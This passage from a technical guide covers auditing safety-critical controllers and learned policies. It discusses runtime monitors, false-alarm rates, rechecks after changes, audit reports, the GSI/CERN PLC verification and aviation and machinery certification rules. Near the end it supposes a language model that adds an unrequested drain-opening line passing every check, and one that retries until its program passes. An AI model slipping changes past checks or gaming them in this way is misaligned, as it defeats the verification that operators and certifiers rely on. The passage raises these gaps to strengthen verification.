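The guarantee of a ModelPlex controller monitor doesn't depend on how the controller arrived at a command, so engineers can retrain a learned policy without invalidating the safety argument, as long as the monitor, the fallback and the plant stay the same. The new policy may trigger the fallback more often, which affects performance but doesn't make the system less safe.

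The switch has to happen while the fallback can still help. Suppose a 10-litre tank fills at 1 litre per second, the monitor measures the level every 2 seconds, and the valve takes 3 seconds to close. Up to 5 litres can flow in after the level passes the switching point, so that point can't be higher than 5 litres if the tank is not to overflow. Measuring every 0.1 seconds raises this limit to 6.9 litres, though a faster valve would help more.

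For more complicated plants, engineers need to know the states from which the fallback can recover. They can calculate a region in advance, for instance with a Lyapunov function, but such regions are often much smaller than necessary. Calculating reachable states during operation is more precise but may overload a small computer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) does most of the computation in advance and adapts the region to the situation during operation. It also allows switching between several fallback controllers. In three test runs, the fallback took over three times in total, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the lateral deviation stayed below the limit of one metre. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the fallback would take over in regular use.

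The fallback needs its own audit. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow, but it may cause a different accident if the tank supplies cooling water to a machine.

### How often monitors for learned policies are wrong

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested monitors on two learned policies that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. These monitors predict whether the robot will fail at its task. They don't check its steps against a verified model. The researchers set each alarm threshold so that 5 percent of successful runs in a validation set would trigger a false alarm, and then measured the rate on other runs:

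| Monitor | Policy | False alarms on new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the arm last made progress | OpenVLA-OFT | 7.25% |
| Time since the arm last made progress | π0.5 | 7.04% |
| Classifier on the network's internal values | OpenVLA-OFT | 26.5% |
| Disagreement among sampled actions | π0.5 | 2.3% |

An auditor should therefore ask for the measured rate instead of the target. Even the measured rates may be too optimistic for the progress and disagreement monitors, because the new runs involved the same basic tasks as the validation set.

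Whether a 7 percent false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how much the monitor saves by catching failures and loses through false alarms. In the researchers' model, an alarm stops the robot, resets the scene and starts again. The model assigns a penalty of one unit to the reset and 0.1 to a typical successful run. Out of 1,000 runs of the first policy, about 137 fail, and the progress monitor catches 121 of them. Each catch saves 87 steps on average, or about 0.09 units. Each false alarm adds about 1.24 units, because a run that would have succeeded has to start over. The monitor breaks even at about nine false alarms, or 1 percent of the successful runs, but it raises about 63. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 percent.

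These limits don't apply to safety monitors in general. Every failure in the study was a timeout, so the only loss was time. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the same formula would allow about 11 percent false alarms, and the progress monitor would be worth using.

The alarms also often came too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored saved moments from 66 failed runs and tried different responses. Only 14 of these runs had a moment from which simply continuing gave the robot at least an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when they also allowed a scripted recovery, in which the arm releases the object and backs away. In the 14 runs where continuing could work, each monitor raised its alarm after the last such moment more than half the time. Random alarms were also late in about 73 percent of cases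 for one policy, so the monitors may be late mainly because these moments tend to come early.

Blocking bad actions doesn't ensure a good outcome either. In their survey of software agents, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which intercepting most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safe completion of the task. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way of verifying such agents, but its guarantees cover only one step or a few.

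### Checking the monitor, including one written by a language model

If a monitor is wrong, operators may trust a check that doesn't work. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool for monitors written in Copilot, a language NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers. The tool proves that the generated C code gives the same outputs as the original monitor. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* presents VeriPhy, which produces verified executables from models written in the logic ModelPlex uses.

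A simpler option is to compare two monitors. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) ran its monitor and an independent engine, MonPoly, on 18 recorded missions. Both reported violations at the same six points and no others. The comparison would not reveal a mistake in the requirements, which both monitors share.

Language models can write monitors too. In 2024, Cohen and Peled had GPT-4 translate English requirements into temporal formulas about the past and then write a Python monitor for each formula. Like the earlier monitor for the cleaning agent, each one stores only what its formula needs, not the whole run. It keeps the previous and current truth values of every part of the formula, a method Cohen and Peled explained in the prompts.

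GPT-4 translated 28 of 30 requirements correctly, compared with 13 for GPT-3.5 given the same prompt. The researchers then generated monitors for 15 requirements and compared each with an existing tool on 1,000 random runs. They report that 94.34 percent of the monitors were accurate. No whole number of monitors out of 15 gives this percentage, so it may refer to something else, such as individual runs.

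GPT-4 also tested each monitor on two runs it had written, one that should pass and one that should fail. This self-check was right about 11 of the 15 monitors and wrongly rejected the other four. Faulty test runs are a likely cause, because only 87 percent of GPT-4's passing examples and 94 percent of its failing ones were correct in a separate test. The self-check never accepted a faulty monitor, but there were probably too few faulty monitors to show that it reliably catches them. Newer models would probably do better, but for an audit it's still safer to have the language model draft the formula and an established tool generate the monitor.

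### Changes that require a new check

Some changes void a verdict even if no monitor raises an alarm:

| Change | What may no longer be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | the network is the one that the auditor verified | verify the new network, or repeat the extraction and conformance tests |
| Online adaptation | the weights stay fixed | verify each update before installing it, or rely on a monitor and fallback that don't adapt |
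| Regenerated code | the model describes this program | have a solver search for an input and stored state on which the old and new code differ |
| New compiler or board | integer widths, rounding and timing match the model | check the generated C with the new settings and repeat the tests on the device |
| Replaced sensor | readings have the same range and meaning | compare readings with known levels, then review the definitions |
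| Plant wear | valves close fully and in time | measure closing times and leaks, and look for more frequent model-monitor alarms |
| New cycle time | timers and scan counts behave as in the model | measure the shortest and longest scans and check that range |

Rerunning the old check isn't always enough. Suppose a technician replaces the tank's 10-bit converter with a 12-bit one, whose readings go up to 4095. A reading of 819 now means the tank is 20 percent full. The program still closes the inlet at that reading, so the tank will never fill beyond about a fifth. With 32-bit integers the check passes anyway, because the specification still defines *high* as `adc >= 819`. Only a comparison with the actual water level shows that the definition is out of date.

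#### A slower scan

A change in scan time is easy to overlook because nobody has to edit the program's timers. With a scan every 10 milliseconds, a 2-second timer fires after 200 scans. With a scan every 15 milliseconds, 133 scans take only 1.995 seconds, so the timer fires after 134 scans, at 2.01 seconds. In a model with a fixed scan time of 10 milliseconds, the timer always fires after 200 scans, so the model's verdict doesn't cover the slower controller.

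The extra 10 milliseconds may be harmless by themselves. But suppose a hoist's 2-second timer switches on the motor, a second timer of 2.01 seconds releases the brake, and the motor must be on for at least one scan before the brake releases. With a 10-millisecond scan, the timers fire in scans 200 and 201, which meets the requirement, but with a 15-millisecond scan both fire in scan 134 and the requirement fails. If the program counted 200 scans instead of using a timer, the motor would start after 3 seconds with the 15-millisecond scan.

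Mitsch and Platzer's tank controller can run more often than every ε seconds without a new proof, but not less often, because the model allows any interval up to ε. If a check assumed a fixed scan time, a change in either direction can cause a fault. In the earlier pump and valve example, the fault appeared when the scans became shorter. Checking a range of scan times from the start avoids some rechecks when the scan time changes.

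#### When a partial recheck is enough

The auditor doesn't always have to start again. A smaller check is enough in these cases:

- **The new code behaves like the old code.** If a solver proves that both give the same outputs and stored values for every input and stored state, all verdicts about the old code carry over, provided the compiler, board and timing haven't changed.
- **The new controller does less.** If every step it can take was already possible in the old model, its safety properties still hold. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of a controller that uses only half the permitted inflow. Requirements that something must happen need a new check.
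- **The change can't affect the requirement.** If neither the changed variables nor anything they influence appears in a requirement, its verdict remains valid.
- **Only the plant has changed.** Verdicts that the auditor obtained with free inputs don't depend on the plant. Only requirements with plant assumptions need another check.
- **A certificate still works.** After retraining, the auditor can test the old barrier function with the new network. If it passes, there is no need to find another.

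A software change can have side effects outside the edited code. A new logging routine may not touch the alarm or the inlet, but it can lengthen the scan from 10 to 15 milliseconds. The auditor should measure the scan time after every software change, even when a partial recheck seems sufficient.

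## Reporting the audit and what certifiers accept

An audit report should let someone who took no part in the work repeat every check and see where each result stops applying. It first has to identify each audited file. The auditor records a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, along with the name and version number, because people edit files without changing either. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one character of the source changes the hash.

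For the tank controller, the report might contain these entries for the Arduino Due, where C's `int` type has 32 bits, and the Arduino Uno, where it has 16:

| Entry | Due | Uno |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `tank.st` and its hash | same file, same hash |
| Build | versions and options of both compilers, hash of the binary | the same items for the Uno |
| Arithmetic | `adc * 100` in 32 bits | `adc * 100` in 16 bits |
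| Inputs | `adc` from 0 to 1023, converter set to 10 bits | `adc` from 0 to 1023, 10-bit converter |
| No arithmetic overflow | safe | violated from a reading of 328 |
| Alarm on and inlet closed at 819 or more | safe | violated by a first reading of 898 |
| Inlet open at 624 or less | safe | no verdict |
| Every alarm ends | safe if the level always falls after the inlet closes | no verdict |
| Tank never overflows | not checked | not checked |

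The Due's converter can also deliver 12-bit readings up to 4095, so the report has to name the setting that limits them to 1023.

The two entries are "no verdict" because C leaves the overflow undefined, so whether the controller meets those requirements depends on the compiler. A checker that assumes the overflow wraps around would pass both, because the inlet would always be open and the alarm always off. Listing them as "safe" on that basis would also make a useless controller appear half correct.

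The auditor can then state the main result for each board in a few sentences:

> If `tank.st` is built as listed and runs on an Arduino Due, and every reading is between 0 and 1023, then the alarm is on and the inlet command is off after every scan with a reading of at least 819. The proof covers runs of any length and assumes that no other task changes the program's variables during a scan. Nobody has yet tested all 1,024 readings on the board.

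> The same program fails on an Arduino Uno. If the first reading is 898, the program leaves the alarm off and opens the inlet. It must not control the tank on this board.

The report also needs to give each verdict's formula, the definitions of the propositions, and the checker's version, engine and settings. The translator's version matters too, because coverage changes between versions. In 2022, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reported that PLCverif covered 25 percent of the instructions for newer PLCs in SCL, Siemens' version of Structured Text. That figure leaves out basic arithmetic and logic, so it understates how many programs the tool could handle.

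For a trained policy, the report has to identify which object the checker searched. The auditor may be able to prove that the extracted machine with a given hash satisfies the formula. The auditor has to make a separate, weaker claim about the network, for example that it agreed with the machine on 369 independent runs, and the report should explain how the auditor chose those runs.

### Independent verification at GSI

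GSI, a heavy-ion research centre in Darmstadt, needed a PLC program to keep people out of areas exposed to particle beams at its new accelerator facility, FAIR. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues describe in *Working Together for Safer Systems* how GSI shared the work with CERN. Engineers at GSI wrote the requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program, and another verified it. According to *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, this separation follows IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, which recommends that an independent body validate critical software. The teams weren't fully independent, because CERN also helped GSI formalise the requirements, and both the developers and the verifiers worked for CERN.

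The hardest part of the verification was writing replacements for Siemens' protected functions. For each one, the verifiers studied the manual, set inputs by hand in Siemens' simulator and recorded the outputs cycle by cycle, so that PLCverif could check the replacement against the recorded outputs. One function, which reports an error when a device's feedback signal is wrong for too long, took about 100 lines of code and six tables of 25 cycles each. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call this a formal assurance of equivalence, but 150 simulated cycles can't establish equivalence. The later account more accurately limits the claim to the simulated scenarios.

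That account also shows why a report should state the cycle time. Its simplified example sets a timer to 400 milliseconds, and a comment gives the cycle time as 200 milliseconds. The error has to appear two cycles after the fault. But the checker settings in the same appendix fix the cycle at 100 milliseconds. After two cycles the timer would have reached only 200 milliseconds, so the check should fail, yet the paper reports a pass. This is probably a slip in the printed version, but readers can't tell which values the verifiers used.

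For the program that stops the beam in a single area, the collaboration found 26 discrepancies:

| Type | Number | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 9 | the program did what the safety engineers wanted, but the specification said something else |
| Implementation | 8 | the specification was right and the program had a bug |
| Documentation | 9 | minor errors, such as misspelled variable names or missing cases |

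Fewer than a third of the findings were faults in the code. Many of the discrepancies CERN has found across its projects concern priorities. For example, one requirement turns an output on when an "up" signal arrives, another turns it off when a "down" signal arrives, and neither covers both arriving together. In a PLC program, the later assignment takes effect, so two programmers can follow the same text and write programs that behave differently. Some specifications also did not identify the exact software in use or define what should happen when hardware fails.

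The engineers corrected the discrepancies until the program matched the formal requirements. They acknowledge that a bug in the verifier could still hide an error. Neither account gives the number of properties checked or the hours spent, so it's hard to estimate how much work a similar audit would take elsewhere. According to GSI (2021), the collaboration started in the second quarter of 2020 and the tests of three connected PLCs took place in November 2021, but that period of about a year and a half includes writing the program.

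### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. In the US, the FAA's circular *AC 20-115C* (2013) and its 2017 successor recognise it as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one. The standard's objectives apply to software regardless of who wrote it, so code from a language model has to meet them too. Reviewers must be able to trace each part of the source to a requirement.

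Learned components don't fit this scheme. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that people can't directly understand a learned model's design or trace its details to functional needs.

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement, lets formal analysis replace some reviews and tests. The method has to be sound, and developers have to justify their assumptions, including those about the target computer and the ranges of the data. A model extracted from code can count as evidence if developers show that it covers everything the code can do and that the compiled program keeps the proven properties. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary. A model fitted to sampled runs of a neural network isn't sound for claims about the network, because the network may behave differently in other runs.

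### Industrial safety functions and machinery

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, assigns them safety integrity levels from 1 to 4 and recommends formal methods more strongly as the level rises. Like DO-178C, it has no separate route for AI-written code, but it has rules for the tools that produce code. If developers have no evidence that a generator meets its specification, as is usual with a language model, they need other effective measures against the faults it could introduce.

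The 2010 edition predates modern neural networks and offers little guidance on training them. It mentions using artificial intelligence to correct faults, but advises against this above level 1. It doesn't prescribe how to obtain a formal model, so an assessor has to judge whether an extracted model represents the program. Translation validation would probably help more with that judgment than the checker's result alone. The CERN and GSI teams describe their approach as compliant with the functional safety standards, but this is their own assessment.

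The EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Software that performs a safety function can itself count as a safety component, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The regulation is stricter about safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and requires an independent body to assess them. It's less clear whether this requirement covers a network whose weights are fixed after training.

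The manufacturer's technical documentation has to show how the machine meets the safety requirements. The regulation doesn't require a particular verification method, so an extracted model can support the case but has no special status. The regulation also requires that a record of safety software versions installed after the sale be kept for five years. The hashes in an audit report would fit well in that record.

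### Learned components in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed guidance on learned components. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, from March 2024, EASA asks for "learning assurance". Among other things, the applicant should:

- define the operating conditions and the range of each parameter,
- set quality requirements for the data and keep training, validation and test data separate,
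- show that converting the network for the device hasn't harmed its established properties,
- assess the differences between the training computer and the device,
- keep the data, the model and the tools under version control.

EASA expects the third item to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. This applies, for example, to a quantised network that no longer brings the water level all the way to its target. For the software that runs the network, EASA refers to its existing guidance for conventional aircraft software.

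These objectives apply to the network on the device, so a state machine extracted from that network helps only as far as the auditor can relate one to the other. If engineers install the extracted machine instead, its table of states probably fits the conventional rules much better, although a regulator may still ask how they obtained it.

The concept papers are non-binding guidance. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, and its consultation closed on 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). Binding rules are also in preparation. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later.

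The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard has a narrower scope. The August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in operation. It also excludes software above level C on the aviation scale, where level A means a failure could be catastrophic. Most of the policies in the earlier sections were trained with reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. The first issue was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

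### Can a qualified checker stand in for an unqualified generator?

In aviation, qualifying a tool means showing that people can rely on its output without verifying it again. DO-330 describes how to do this, with five levels from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. As AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains, the required level depends on the criticality of the software and on what the tool does:

| Software level | Generator whose output becomes part of the software | Checker that also justifies skipping other work | Checker that replaces only its own check |
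|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model seems unlikely to reach TQL-1, because nobody can trace its weights to a set of tool requirements. Qualifying a checker is much more realistic, so an appealing option is to leave the language model unqualified and check everything it writes.

The aviation guidance largely supports this. Pothon explains that a generator needs no qualification if reviews, analyses and other tools verify its output against all applicable DO-178C objectives. Projects with unqualified code generators typically use qualified checkers for this. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) takes a similar position in an informational paper, provided that the verification is independent of the generator. EASA (2026) likewise says in a September conference paper that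 AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified".

The main objection is that a model checker rarely verifies an output fully. People can trust a qualified generator to reproduce its input model without omitting or adding anything, whereas a model checker checks only the formulas it is given. Suppose a language model adds a line to the tank program that opens a drain whenever the reading is 500. All the tank's formulas still pass because none of them involves the drain. A tool can also compare a conventional generator's code with the formal model it was generated from, but a language model often starts from English, so there may be no formal model to compare.

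Gaps in the formulas become more dangerous when the generator can retry until its program passes, and qualifying the checker doesn't remove them. Pothon notes that DO-330 sets additional conditions for using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one.

The checker can depend on other tools. FAS says that tools used to develop or verify a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. A checker that justifies skipping other work on level A or B software needs TQL-4, so this requirement can apply to the tools behind it.

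The objection doesn't rule out unqualified generators, but it limits what a checker can replace. For the tank, the auditor could add a requirement that the program never changes any output except the alarm and the inlet, which would catch the change to the drain. A person would still have to trace every line to a requirement, and the tests on the board would still be needed.
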